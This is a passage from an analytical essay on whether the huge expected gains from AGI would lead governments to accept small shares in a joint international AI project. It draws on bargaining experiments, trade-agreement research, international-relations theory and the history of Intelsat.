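Money spent on citizens plausibly has diminishing returns. A pension that lifts someone out of poverty does more good than the same sum paid to someone who is already comfortable. This should matter to a government that cares about its citizens' living standards, even if its population is large, because the effect depends on wealth per person. Drexler restated his case in a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and added that people can satisfy some desires completely. Many people can also use the same information at once, so they have less reason to fight over it.

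He also noticed that the logarithm might be the wrong scale. It values doubling an income of $100,000 the same as doubling a windfall of $100 million, but most people earning $100,000 would care much more about the first. From the perspective of their current income, extra wealth loses value even faster than the logarithm implies, which would strengthen his argument.

Power is harder to fit into the model. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. The leaders of powerful states may not be like most people. A government that mainly wants to be safe from attack might make a similar choice, since power beyond what safety requires would add little, but one that wants to dominate others might value the last step to dominance more than all the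 earlier ones.

If a government cares only about its share of the world's wealth or power, multiplying the total by a thousand gives it no reason to accept a smaller share. Drexler concedes that his argument doesn't solve this problem. He thinks great abundance could reduce quarrels over status, because the rich could stay ahead of the poor while everyone lived well, but he calls the value some place on power over others "problematic".

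Prestige has the same difficulty, since only one project can be the first to build AGI. The members of a joint project could all claim credit, but a share of the profits could not compensate a government that wanted the achievement to be purely national.

Drexler's calculation applies to a single decision about the entire expansion. If governments instead renegotiated every year over the next few percent of growth, each bargain would resemble the one with a small prize, and a large cumulative gain might never affect their demands. An agreement that fixed long-term shares in advance would avoid this, but only if members believed the shares would still hold once the money arrived.

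States would also have to believe the gains were coming. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that serious policy discussions could not yet assume such abundance. Governments take AI far more seriously now, but the US Council of Economic Advisers still left AGI out of its forecasts in January 2026.

### Bargaining experiments with very large stakes

The ultimatum game is a simple test of whether people will accept a small share of a large sum. A proposer suggests how to divide some money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) reports that responders tend to reject offers below 20–30% of the money, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. It also reports that proposers in industrialised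 societies offer 40–50% on average.

If states behaved in the same way, an ally would refuse a 5% share of an AGI project out of resentment, even if 5% was more than it could get elsewhere. But most experiments use small sums, and someone who refuses $1 out of $20 to make a point loses only $1.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues used much larger sums in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011), an experiment in villages in north-east India. The stakes ranged from 20 rupees (about $0.41) to 20,000 rupees (about $410), in a region where people earned around 100 rupees a day. Proposers seldom make very low offers in an ordinary ultimatum game, so the researchers designed their version to encourage such offers.

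As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a published outline of the experiment, reports that responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers when the stake was about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was about a year's income. Proposers also offered smaller percentages at higher stakes, so responders were accepting worse splits, although the sums they were offered were larger.

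This is the best experimental support for the idea that a small share of a large prize is enough to win agreement. But the sample is small, and one rejection in 24 is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 20%. The high rejection rate when the stakes were a month's income also suggests that stakes have to be very large before people stop refusing.

*The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) describes several theories that predict a larger prize will make agreement easier. In a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, people get satisfaction from punishing unfairness, but that satisfaction is limited and the value of money is not, so at high enough stakes they take the money instead. Richard Thaler made a similar prediction in 1988 about games for $1,000 or $100,000. He expected the smallest offer that people would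 accept to rise with the stake, but more slowly.

In the participation condition, wounded pride acts like a fixed loss that doesn't grow with the prize. If accepting an unfair split feels as bad as losing $50, a person will refuse $10 but accept $1,000. A government might similarly face a week of hostile headlines about a humiliating deal. That would matter little beside a vast economic gain, unless more important concessions also drew worse headlines.

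Karagözoğlu and Urhan, however, reviewed the research on stake size and found no consistent result. They suggest that opposing motives may cancel out. A proposer with more to lose may make a generous offer to avoid rejection, but may also expect the responder to accept a smaller percentage because refusing would mean giving up more money. Many of the studies also had few participants or did not control for participants' wealth.

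Larney and colleagues combined 31 comparisons of high and low stakes, with 3,233 participants in all. In the 13 comparisons from ultimatum games, proposers offered almost the same percentage, on average, at high stakes as at low ones. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14).

The other eighteen came from the dictator game, in which the recipient has to accept whatever the proposer gives. Proposers gave slightly smaller percentages at high stakes (by about 0.14 standard deviations), and the drop seemed to grow as the gap between the stakes widened. The ability to refuse may therefore protect the weaker party's share when more money is involved, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two games could be due to chance.

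These averages measure what proposers offer, not whether responders become more willing to accept low offers, so they don't contradict the Indian result. But they suggest that a larger prize need not make a deal more lopsided. A country such as the Netherlands, which could withhold ASML's machines, might get about the same share of a large prize as of a small one.

Governments differ from villagers in ways that limit what these experiments can predict, and the most important difference is what happens if they refuse a deal. A villager who refuses an offer gets nothing, whether the stake is 20 rupees or 20,000, so the experiments test only the case in which a larger prize doesn't improve the alternative to a deal. A government that refuses to join an AI project can buy access, form another coalition or build its own model, and some of those alternatives become more valuable as AI does.

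Governments can also reply with a counter-offer, and they answer to legislatures and voters. Unlike a villager with a single chance at a year's income, they will negotiate with the same partners again, so they have a reason to refuse a poor deal now to get better ones later.

The money in the experiments was a windfall. Larney and her colleagues left out games in which participants had earned their money, because earlier studies had found that people give away less of what they have earned. Americans may well feel that their companies earned the profits from AI. If so, these games overstate how much Americans would offer.

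The participants in these games also knew the stake, whereas nobody knows what AGI will be worth. Larney and her colleagues excluded games that kept the stake secret from the responder, after earlier research found that proposers in such games offered less and responders accepted less. Something similar could happen if the leading state knew much more than its partners about what its laboratories were about to produce.

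The largest stake tested in India was worth only about a year's income. Drexler has in mind a thousandfold increase in resources, which no experimenter can offer a participant.

### Evidence from trade agreements

Trade agreements show what governments do when they expect to gain. In 2004 the economists Scott Baier and Jeffrey Bergstrand tested whether countries sign free-trade agreements where the economic benefits should be largest. They used a model of world trade to identify the pairs that would gain most. These pairs tend to be neighbours with large economies of similar size, far from other markets.

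They then compared the predictions with the agreements in force among 1,431 pairs of countries in 1996. Using only economic characteristics, their statistical model correctly identified 85% of the 286 pairs that had an agreement and 97% of the 1,145 pairs that did not. The model's success with the pairs that had an agreement suggests that governments respond to expected gains. Identifying those pairs was much harder than scoring well overall, since guessing "no" for every pair would have been right 80% of the time.

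The result may overstate how much states respond to expected gains. Neighbouring countries with large, similar economies often have close political ties too, and those ties could be why they sign. The pairs of countries also don't all represent separate decisions, because when a bloc such as the European Union admits a member, it adds a new pair for every existing member.

The gains from a trade agreement are also easier to divide than those from an AI project. Each country receives most of its gain directly, through cheaper imports and better access for its exporters, so the members don't have to pool the profits and agree on how to split them. These gains usually amount to a few percent of national income at most, which is too small to show whether governments would accept a smaller share of an enormous gain.

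Baier and Bergstrand's model also estimates how much better off two countries would be with an agreement than without one. Their result therefore doesn't show that governments would respond to a larger joint gain if each could also get more without an agreement.

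## Why might a larger prize make agreement harder?

A joint AI project may never start even if every state would gain more from it than from working alone. Governments may delay in the hope of better terms, refuse a deal that strengthens a rival, or stay out because much of the benefit will reach them anyway. A larger prize can make each of these choices more tempting, though it also means states lose more if they fail to agree.

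### Holding out for better terms

In the 1980s, political scientists argued that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, since each can punish the other later for breaking a deal. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted that this makes deals easier to enforce but added that it can make them harder to reach. States have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and they have more reason to bargain hard over its terms if it will last for decades.

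In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to give in, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. If they don't settle at once, the average delay is

*delay* = *D* / (*r* × *G*)

Here *D* is the amount in dispute each year, which is the difference between a state's better deal and its worse one. *G* is the sum of what each state would gain each year from its worse deal, compared with no deal. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less the states value a benefit for each year they wait. It is low when they are patient and expect the deal to last.

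Fearon gives an example in which winning the dispute is worth 20% more to a state than losing it. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay is one year, and they have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. If they discount it by 5%, the average delay doubles to two years. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one side may give in immediately.

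The formula contains no separate term for the size of the prize. If a project becomes ten times as valuable and everything else grows in proportion, *D* and *G* both grow tenfold and the delay stays the same.

### When five more percentage points are worth waiting for

In the earlier example of a project worth $100 billion a year, the partner needed at least $20 billion a year to join. Suppose the leading state offers 25%, which would leave the partner $5 billion a year better off than staying out, but the partner wants 30%. Holding out for a year costs the partner $5 billion. If the leading state then gives in, the partner gets $5 billion more than the original offer in every remaining year.

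Assume that the partner can still take the original offer if its gamble fails, and ignore interest. Waiting pays when

*p* × *E* × (*T* − 1) > *g*

where *p* is the chance that the leading state gives in, *E* is the extra money per year, *T* is the number of years for which the project would pay out if they agreed today, and *g* is what the partner loses by going without the present offer for a year. The table shows how likely success must be.

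| Years of payments if they agree today | $100 billion a year, or ten times that if outside options and costs also grow tenfold | $1,000 billion a year, nothing else grows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | Never worth waiting |
| 6 | 20% | 92% |
| 11 | 10% | 46% |
| 21 | 5% | 23% |

A partner negotiating a three-year arrangement should hold out only if it has at least a 50% chance of success, but for a 21-year arrangement a 5% chance is enough. A larger prize doesn't change this calculation if the partner's alternatives improve at the same rate. If they don't, the larger prize makes waiting much less attractive, because the partner would be giving up $230 billion to pursue an extra $50 billion a year.

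Fearon's formula gives similar results when both states hold out. With a discount rate of 10% and two possible deals five percentage points apart, in the middle of the range that both states would accept, the average delay in the original example is 3.3 years. If the prize grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the average delay falls to seven months. But if the leading state's prospects outside the project improve so much that it demands 70% instead of 60%, only ten points remain to bargain over and the average delay rises to ten years.

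These results assume that the states still disagree over five points, but they may make more ambitious demands when there is more to bargain over. If the gap between their demands widens in proportion to the range of acceptable splits, a larger prize leaves the delay at 3.3 years and makes each year of it cost far more.

The argument that abundance makes states less demanding works only if an agreement fixes shares for a long time, but such an agreement also gives negotiators the most reason to hold out for better terms.

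### How well the model fits real negotiations

Fearon points to trade talks, in which governments expect the rules to bind them for many years. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, shortly before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the next major dispute over farm subsidies, during the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down.

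His other main case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. The arms race was costly for both countries, but Dulles thought the Soviet Union would have to concede first. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow could reason the same way.

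By contrast, governments often agree quickly on short-term measures such as a joint intervention in currency markets. This fits the model, but trade rules are also more complicated than a currency intervention and affect more domestic interests. Fearon acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics also cause delays, and he did not test the effect of duration separately from them.

The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. Governments could divide the profits of an AI project by any percentage. In standard models that allow any split, governments that know each other's position agree immediately. When each side is unsure what the other would accept, theory offers no single prediction. Delay can then be evidence that a state can do without a deal, because such a state will hold out longer than one that can't. Partners that can see little of what American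 laboratories are doing might reasonably doubt what the United States told them about its alternatives.

A project with many members also gives each member a reason to settle, since the others may go ahead without that member. Fearon mentions the talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, when France and Germany threatened to form their own free-trade area if Britain kept obstructing. In the 21-year example above, a 10% risk of exclusion raises the chance of success the partner needs for holding out to be worthwhile from 5% to 15%. This threat should work well on a country that contributes only money, but badly on the Netherlands, because the others need ASML's machines.

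### When a deal strengthens a rival

A state that holds out wants the deal but is waiting for better terms. A state may also refuse a profitable deal because a rival would profit more. Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), against scholars who thought international institutions could overcome most obstacles to cooperation. He thought they had misunderstood the realist school of international relations. In his view, states have no world government to protect them and a partner may later become an enemy, so they worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others.

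Grieco expressed the idea in a simple formula. If a state gains *a* from a deal and its partner gains *b*, the deal is worth

*a* − *k*(*b* − *a*)

to the state, where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. A state with *k* = 0 cares only about its own gain. A state with *k* = 1 counts each dollar by which the other pulls ahead as a dollar lost.

If two states divide a gain between them, each will refuest any share smaller than *k* / (1 + 2*k*). This minimum is a third when *k* = 1 and 44% when *k* = 4. It doesn't depend on the size of the gain, so a 5% share is as unacceptable when the gain is $10 trillion as when it is $10 billion. Both states will always accept an equal split, because neither falls behind.

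The formula assumes that refusing a deal leaves things as they are, which may not be true in an AI race. Suppose that if a state with *k* = 1 refuses to cooperate, it has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize and its rival has an 80% chance. If the rival wins, the gap between them will be larger than under almost any deal. The state should then accept any share above 20%, although it would have demanded a third if refusing had kept the two level. Fear of falling behind can therefore push the weaker state into a project if it thinks it will probably lose the race.

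### Why more countries weaken the worry

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains are a serious obstacle mainly when there are only two states. Suppose country A gains 10 from a deal and country B gains 12. If they are the only two countries, A falls 2 behind. If there are ten equally important countries, A still falls 2 behind B but gains 10 on each of the other eight, which get nothing. Refusing is also riskier when there are more countries, because B could make the same deal with C and leave A behind both.

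Snidal acknowledged that the worry could still affect cooperation when a few states matter much more than the rest. AI fits this description fairly well. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, so each may care far more about the other's progress than about anyone else's. Germany's relations with Japan are closer to Snidal's ten-country case.

The worry also depends on who the partner is. The Open University's *China and the USA* explains that even many realists expect states to care most about relative gains when dealing with a powerful and hostile rival, and less when dealing with states that pose little threat. Among allies, concern about relative gains may even encourage agreement. An American government might let allies have a generous share of a joint project if the project helped them all pull ahead of China.

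### Wealth that can become military power

Robert Powell explained why a government might worry about relative gains even if it doesn't care about its ranking. A richer rival might use its advantage to threaten or attack it, so the government might refuse the deal to protect its own future wealth and safety.

A deal might bring one state $100 billion a year and its rival $200 billion. The state fears that the rival could later use its greater strength to force concessions costing $2,000 billion a year. The deal is bad for the state if it raises the chance of this by more than five percentage points. If the gains were ten times larger and the possible loss were the same, the deal would be worth accepting unless the chance rose by more than 50 points. A larger prize therefore helps only if the expected loss grows more slowly than the gain. The expected loss could grow because a rival with ten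 times as much new wealth could buy more weapons, and the state would have more to lose.

Powell's argument is less worrying when the attacker would suffer heavy losses from using force. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, the United States or China would face extreme losses if it attacked the other. AI could weaken that deterrent if it helped one side find the other's missiles or disable its communications. A frontier model may be able to both do office work and assist in a cyberattack, so members that share it for economic reasons would also be sharing a military asset.

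Fearon adds that even if a rival can't credibly promise not to misuse its gains, relative gains prevent a deal only if the two states can't divide the gains so that neither becomes relatively stronger. Members of a joint AI project could adjust dividends quite easily, but balancing the military knowledge that each took home would be harder.

The historical evidence is mixed. Grieco studied trade talks between the United States and the European Community, and Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japan. Both found that governments bargained hard over who would gain more, but Fearon sees little sign in either case that the governments feared military threats or economic extortion. A government can seek a larger share because it wants more. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes that any division of a good is relative. When China and India reaffirmed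 their existing border in 1993, India got less than it wanted and China kept what it had.

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found better support for the security explanation. Countries traded more freely with their military allies than with other countries, as one would expect if governments worried about making enemies richer. Allies may also trade more for other reasons, such as similar political systems.

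### Do citizens want rivals to lose?

Elected governments also have to consider what voters will accept. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked 2,350 Americans about a trade policy. Some read that it would create jobs in both the United States and the partner country, and others read that it would create American jobs but cost the partner jobs. Average support was almost identical in the two groups. Respondents cared whether Americans gained and were, on the whole, indifferent to the effect on the partner country.

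The average combined two groups with opposite preferences. Mutz and Kim had earlier measured social dominance orientation, which is how far a person favours hierarchy between groups. People who scored above the median preferred the policy that hurt the partner, and people below it preferred the one that helped both countries. The half of respondents who thought trade helps one country at another's expense also preferred the policy that hurt the partner.

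In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, Yeung and Quek ran an experiment with 1,733 Americans to separate the wish to stay ahead of another country from the willingness to harm it (*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, 2022). Some participants considered removing import limits, which would benefit both countries. Others considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the other country. Half of each group also read that the effect on foreigners would be much larger than the effect on Americans. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 6.

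| Policy and partner | Support without the extra information | Support after learning that the foreign effect was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain, partner is China | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Both gain, partner is unnamed | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Americans gain, China loses | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Americans gain, unnamed partner loses | 3.4 | 2.6 |

When both countries would gain, participants disliked a deal that gave China more. For an unnamed country, the effect was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. But participants also disliked a policy that would inflict large losses on foreigners, even when the foreigners were Chinese. Yeung and Quek suggest that these two motives may have cancelled each other out in Mutz and Kim's averages.

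Even after learning that China would gain more, participants rated the mutually beneficial policy above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Many voters may therefore complain about a deal that favours a rival but not oppose it. The sample came from an online work platform, though the results held when the researchers weighted it to resemble the population.

An ally can arouse the same jealousy. In an experiment by David Rousseau that Yeung and Quek describe, Americans considered an agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to a partner. They were less willing to support it if the partner was China or Japan than if it was Russia or Canada. Japan was an American ally but also an economic competitor. *How Much Is One American Worth?* reports that Americans and Canadians gave even less weight to foreigners' livelihoods when they saw trade as a competition.

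Some people also enjoy having what others can't get. Imas, Madarász and Sarsons (2025), in *Jealousy of Trade*, identified them by testing whether they would pay more for an object when others were more likely to be excluded from it. The study then asked about a 15% tariff that would raise prices for Americans. These people were 12.3 percentage points more likely than others to support the tariff when it would also hurt the foreign country. They were also more likely to endorse policies that would raise prices at home but keep American living standards above China's.

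A technology that everyone wants and only one country has would appeal strongly to such voters. In the model that Imas and colleagues use, these voters' satisfaction comes from foreigners' unmet demand, so it could grow as AI became more desirable. The benefits of sharing would also grow, and the experiment doesn't show which would grow faster.

None of these surveys asked about AI. Many respondents already had opinions about trade, and few would have expected a tariff to decide which country became the strongest military power. Because AGI could decide that, people might be more hostile to rivals when considering a joint AGI project, or more favourable if they feared an uncontrolled race.

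### Leaving the work to others

A state may decline to join because it gains more by staying out, even if it accepts the terms and fears no one. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would sign an environmental agreement that no authority could enforce. Such an agreement is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that it can attract many members only when cooperation achieves little more than countries would have achieved separately, and that few countries sign when the potential gains are large.

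A simplified model shows why a larger prize might make agreement harder. Twenty identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of $10 billion, and every cut benefits all twenty, whether or not they have signed a treaty. The countries that sign cut pollution if doing so is worthwhile for them as a group.

| Benefit to each country from one country's cut | Countries that join | Gain per country if all twenty cut pollution | Part of the possible gain achieved |
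|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | 17 | $2 billion | 85% |
| $1.5 billion | 7 | $20 billion | 35% |
| $4 billion | 3 | $70 billion | 15% |

In the last row, three members each receive $12 billion in benefits for a cost of $10 billion. If one left, the other two would receive only $8 billion each and would stop cutting, so nobody leaves. A fourth country, however, would pay $10 billion to increase its own benefits by $4 billion, so it does better by staying out and receiving the $12 billion that the members' cuts already provide. As each cut becomes more valuable, fewer members are needed to sustain the agreement, and more countries can rely on those members' cuts without joining.

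The result depends on outsiders receiving the full benefit. If the three members could keep most of it, an outsider would receive less than $12 billion, while the fourth member would receive $16 billion and pay $10 billion, a net gain of $6 billion. If outsiders received less than half of what members did, the fourth country would join, and so would every country after it. A larger prize would then attract members instead of discouraging them.

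### Which AI benefits can a project withhold?

Economists call a benefit excludable if its provider can keep others from enjoying it. A joint AI project would produce both kinds.

| Benefit | Could outsiders be kept from it? |
|---|---|
| Dividends and votes | Yes |
| Use of the best models | Mostly, if the project prevents theft and resale |
| Technical knowledge | For a time, until staff move or competitors work it out |
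| New medicines and cheaper goods | Partly, but members' companies will want to export them |
| Published safety research | No |
| Lower risk of a worldwide AI catastrophe | No |

The commercial case for a project rests mainly on benefits near the top of the table, so Barrett's result is a poor guide to whether countries would join a profitable company that sold access to its models.

Dividends raise a different problem, because money paid to one member is not available to another. Existing members welcome every newcomer in the pollution model, but in an AI project they may want to admit only those that bring chips, energy or expertise worth more than their share of the profits. The project could then stay small because its members refused to admit more states.

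Safety is much closer to Barrett's case. If a joint project reduced the risk of a catastrophe by slowing a race, Brazil would be safer whether or not it contributed. The more dangerous people believed the race to be, the more valuable that protection would be, and the more Brazil could gain by letting others pay for it.

However, free riding by countries with small AI industries might do little harm. The pollution model assumes that all countries contribute equally, so an agreement with three members out of twenty achieves only 15% of the possible gain. Frontier AI depends on far fewer countries. If the United States and China both restrained their developers, they could remove much of the danger even if countries such as Brazil didn't join. Neither could rely on the other to provide the same protection alone, so both have a stronger reason to take part.

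A project could also attach conditions to benefits that are open to non-members. Forethought, for example, proposes giving equity to countries that train no frontier models. These countries would get money without joining, but the offer would still encourage the restraint that the project needs.

### When these obstacles outweigh a larger prize

A larger prize does little to stop a state from holding out if the present offer is barely better than its alternatives. The risk of holding out is greatest when the agreement will fix shares for decades, no credible deadline is approaching and the others can't proceed without that state. An indispensable chip supplier may meet all these conditions, but a middle power that contributes only money usually won't. A larger prize should make that middle power settle sooner, as long as its prospects outside the project don't improve too.

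Between the United States and China, concern about relative gains is likely to be the greater obstacle. It outweighs the attraction of a larger prize if the expected damage from a stronger rival grows faster than a state's own gain, and if the two can't divide money and technology so as to preserve the balance between them. A state that expects to lose a race may still prefer a deal, but the one that expects to win has less reason to help its rival catch up, and more of its voters are likely to object.

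Free riding becomes the main obstacle if a project mostly offers protection from shared risks and can succeed without a particular country. If that country comes to see the danger as greater, it will want the project to exist more but won't be more willing to pay for it. Reserving profits and secure access for members would give it a reason to join, unless it could buy access nearly as good.

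## What does the history of Intelsat show?

In 1964 the United States was far ahead in satellite technology, yet it invited its allies to become joint owners of Intelsat, the first worldwide satellite communications network. They accepted terms that gave the United States most of the votes. Forethought treats this as proof that a multilateral project for a valuable technology can work. Intelsat's history may also suggest that large expected gains make agreement easier, but that depends on what each side hoped to get.

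### How Intelsat began

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Forethought recounts that two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The United States was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. A report from Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite communications system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May.

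AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, already planned to use satellites at medium altitude, probably the fastest way to start an international service. These satellites move across the sky, so a system needs many of them and expensive ground stations. The US government came to prefer geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. The technology was less developed, but it worked with simpler ground stations that poorer countries could more easily afford.

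Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962. It created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with foreign partners. Communications companies held half the shares and the public held the other half, while the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. The Act also told Comsat to pay attention to the needs of less developed countries, according to Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*

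European governments met three times in 1963 and decided to bargain as a group. They held exploratory talks with the Americans in Rome in February 1964, and an interim agreement opened for signature in Washington that August. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed. Intelsat launched it as Early Bird in April 1965. Its service reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. By then more than 60 countries had joined, according to the University of Otago.

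### What members paid and what they received

The interim agreement is in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Its annex lists nineteen countries, each with a quota. A member's quota was its percentage of the costs, of the ownership and of the votes. The governments expected the system to cost $200 million, so the quotas convert easily into money:

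| Member | Quota | Share of the expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5 million |
| Japan | 2.0% | $4 million |
| Netherlands | 1.0% | $2 million |
| Eleven other European states | 8.9% | $17.8 million |

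Negotiators based the quotas on how much each country would probably use the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought's report gives the opening American share as 60.1%, which is probably a typo for 61.0%. The agreement reserved up to 17% for later members and reduced everyone else's quota in proportion. A 60.1% share could therefore have fallen to 49.9%, short of a majority, while a 61.0% share could have fallen only to 50.6%, close to the 50.5% minimum that Forethought also reports.

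Members received four things in return. They could send traffic through the satellites from their own ground stations. They earned a return on their capital. Their companies could bid for contracts, which went to the best offer on quality, price and delivery. Comsat, as manager, had to spread the work in proportion to quotas only when bids were comparable. This rule must have suited experienced American suppliers. Members could also use inventions developed under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's equipment.

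Under the agreement, members did not share the cost of developing rockets and had no right to the technical data about them. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead, and at the time the United States was the only member able to launch a satellite.

Intelsat's investors could not expect to share a large monopoly profit. As a general rule, the charges for using the satellites were set to cover running costs, repay the capital and provide "adequate compensation" for its use. This is similar to how a regulator sets prices for a water company.

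Linking ownership to use also reduced quarrels about prices. If a member owns a fraction *q* of the system and accounts for a fraction *u* of its use, and users together pay *R* a year towards capital, the member's net gain from these payments is

(*q* − *u*) × *R*

If users pay $40 million a year, a member with 10% of the use and 6% of the shares pays $4 million and gets back $2.4 million, so it loses $1.6 million. If the price doubles and use stays the same, it loses $3.2 million. A member with 10% of both gets back what it paid at any price. The interim quotas were based on forecasts, so they matched use only roughly. The permanent agreements that replaced them in 1973 tied investment to measured use. An AI project in which the United States owned most of the shares while other countries did much of the buying would lack the protection against price disputes that comes from matching shares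 to use.

The Netherlands accepted 1% of Intelsat's returns, but it also paid only 1% of the costs and expected to make about 1% of the calls. This weakens the inference that the Dutch government settled for a small share of a valuable project. The terms favoured the United States mainly by giving it more control over the system.

### How the votes worked

A committee of larger members and groups of smaller ones ran Intelsat. Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could outvote everyone else, as long as other members with a combined 8.5 votes attended the meeting.

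Fourteen kinds of decision required the agreement of both the United States and members with at least 12.5 further votes. These included the type of satellite, the budget, the charges and any contract above $500,000. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so at least four votes had to come from Europe. If the committee still disagreed after sixty days, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 further votes for certain decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply all the votes the Americans needed, which may be why Washington had insisted on inviting them.

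Europe's position could also weaken as countries joined:

| Votes | At the start | With the full 17% for new members |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Western Europe | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

In the second case, the United States could get 12.5 votes without any of the original European members by winning over the three other allies and about a third of the newcomers. According to Forethought, the United States expected developing countries to accept its terms readily. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, but members who know they would lose a vote may give way beforehand.

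### Why the United States shared the system

If the US government had mainly wanted profit, it could have let AT&T go ahead. Slotten notes in *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity* that private systems would probably have concentrated on profitable routes to Europe and other rich regions. The Kennedy administration chose a single world system instead, partly because it was competing with the Soviet Union and wanted a quick success in space and influence in newly independent countries. It also wanted to prevent an AT&T monopoly, and the military preferred geostationary satellites because their ground stations could be small and portable.

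Forethought notes that the United States committed itself to an international system before it had consulted foreign governments or had a serious plan for how one would work, so those governments did not push it into the decision. Comsat raised $200 million when it sold shares in June 1964, and investors wanted more shares than it offered. The prospect of profit therefore helped to raise money for the American share, but it doesn't explain why the government wanted foreign partners.

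The historian Asif Siddiqi (2025), reviewing Slotten's 2022 history of the period in *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, finds it perhaps too generous about American motives. He suggests the same events could show the United States offering poorer countries small benefits to secure international rules that would keep it dominant for decades. In his account, Comsat's most important task was to reserve a large block of radio frequencies for its own use, and American officials lobbied other governments to vote for this against their own interests. If he is right, long-term commercial advantage mattered more than the official aims suggest. But that advantage came from controlling the system, so it doesn't explain a willingness to share control.

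The United States could have built and launched the satellites alone, but it needed other countries to complete international calls. A link between New York and Paris required a ground station in France, which the French government would have had to build or permit. Governments also allocated radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, where each country had one vote. The United States therefore had a worse alternative to cooperating than its technical lead implied. An AI developer needs much less from its foreign customers, because it can serve anyone with an internet connection unless their government blocks access.

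### Why the allies accepted

European governments had reason to dislike satellites, a cheaper technology that could take traffic from their undersea cables and radio links, some of them built for their colonies. They considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that European technology was not advanced enough. They were right about the timing. France and Germany launched Europe's first communications satellite in 1974 on an American rocket, and until 1979 Europe had no rocket of its own that could put one into geostationary orbit.

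The allies had no European system, so their realistic alternative to joining was to buy service from a network in which they had no vote and whose technology they could not study. Joining cost little by comparison. Britain's contribution of $16.8 million would be about $170 million today, at Forethought's conversion rate. Members could withdraw at three months' notice if they paid what they owed, and nobody had to contribute to costs above the original $200 million. The allies also bargained for a promise to renegotiate the whole arrangement within a few years.

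Larger expected gains should help most in a case like Intelsat. If satellites had been worth ten times as much in 1964, the Europeans would still have had no way to launch them and would have lost more by being left out, so they might well have accepted even worse terms. But the United States would have given up more by sharing, and we can't tell from the record whether its political aims would still have been enough to persuade it to share.

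Stephen Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that the relative bargaining power of states largely settled such questions. In his view, governments dealing with communications usually knew that several arrangements would make everyone better off than having none, but they disagreed about which to choose because each favoured different countries. He describes this as a dispute over points on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. His account differs from that of economists, who often explain international organisations as solutions to a shared problem, such as a lack of trustworthy information.

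The 1964 agreement fits this description. Both sides preferred a joint system to separate failures, and the United States, which had the rockets, got the majority. Its allies had enough leverage, through ground stations and frequencies, to obtain some protection. Where one side was much stronger and states disagreed about basic principles, as with radio broadcasts across borders, Krasner finds that no agreement emerged and the stronger states acted as they wished. On this view, larger expected gains would make an agreement more valuable without changing who could dictate its terms. They might also tempt a state that needed nobody's consent to proceed without an agreement.

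### What happened as satellites became profitable

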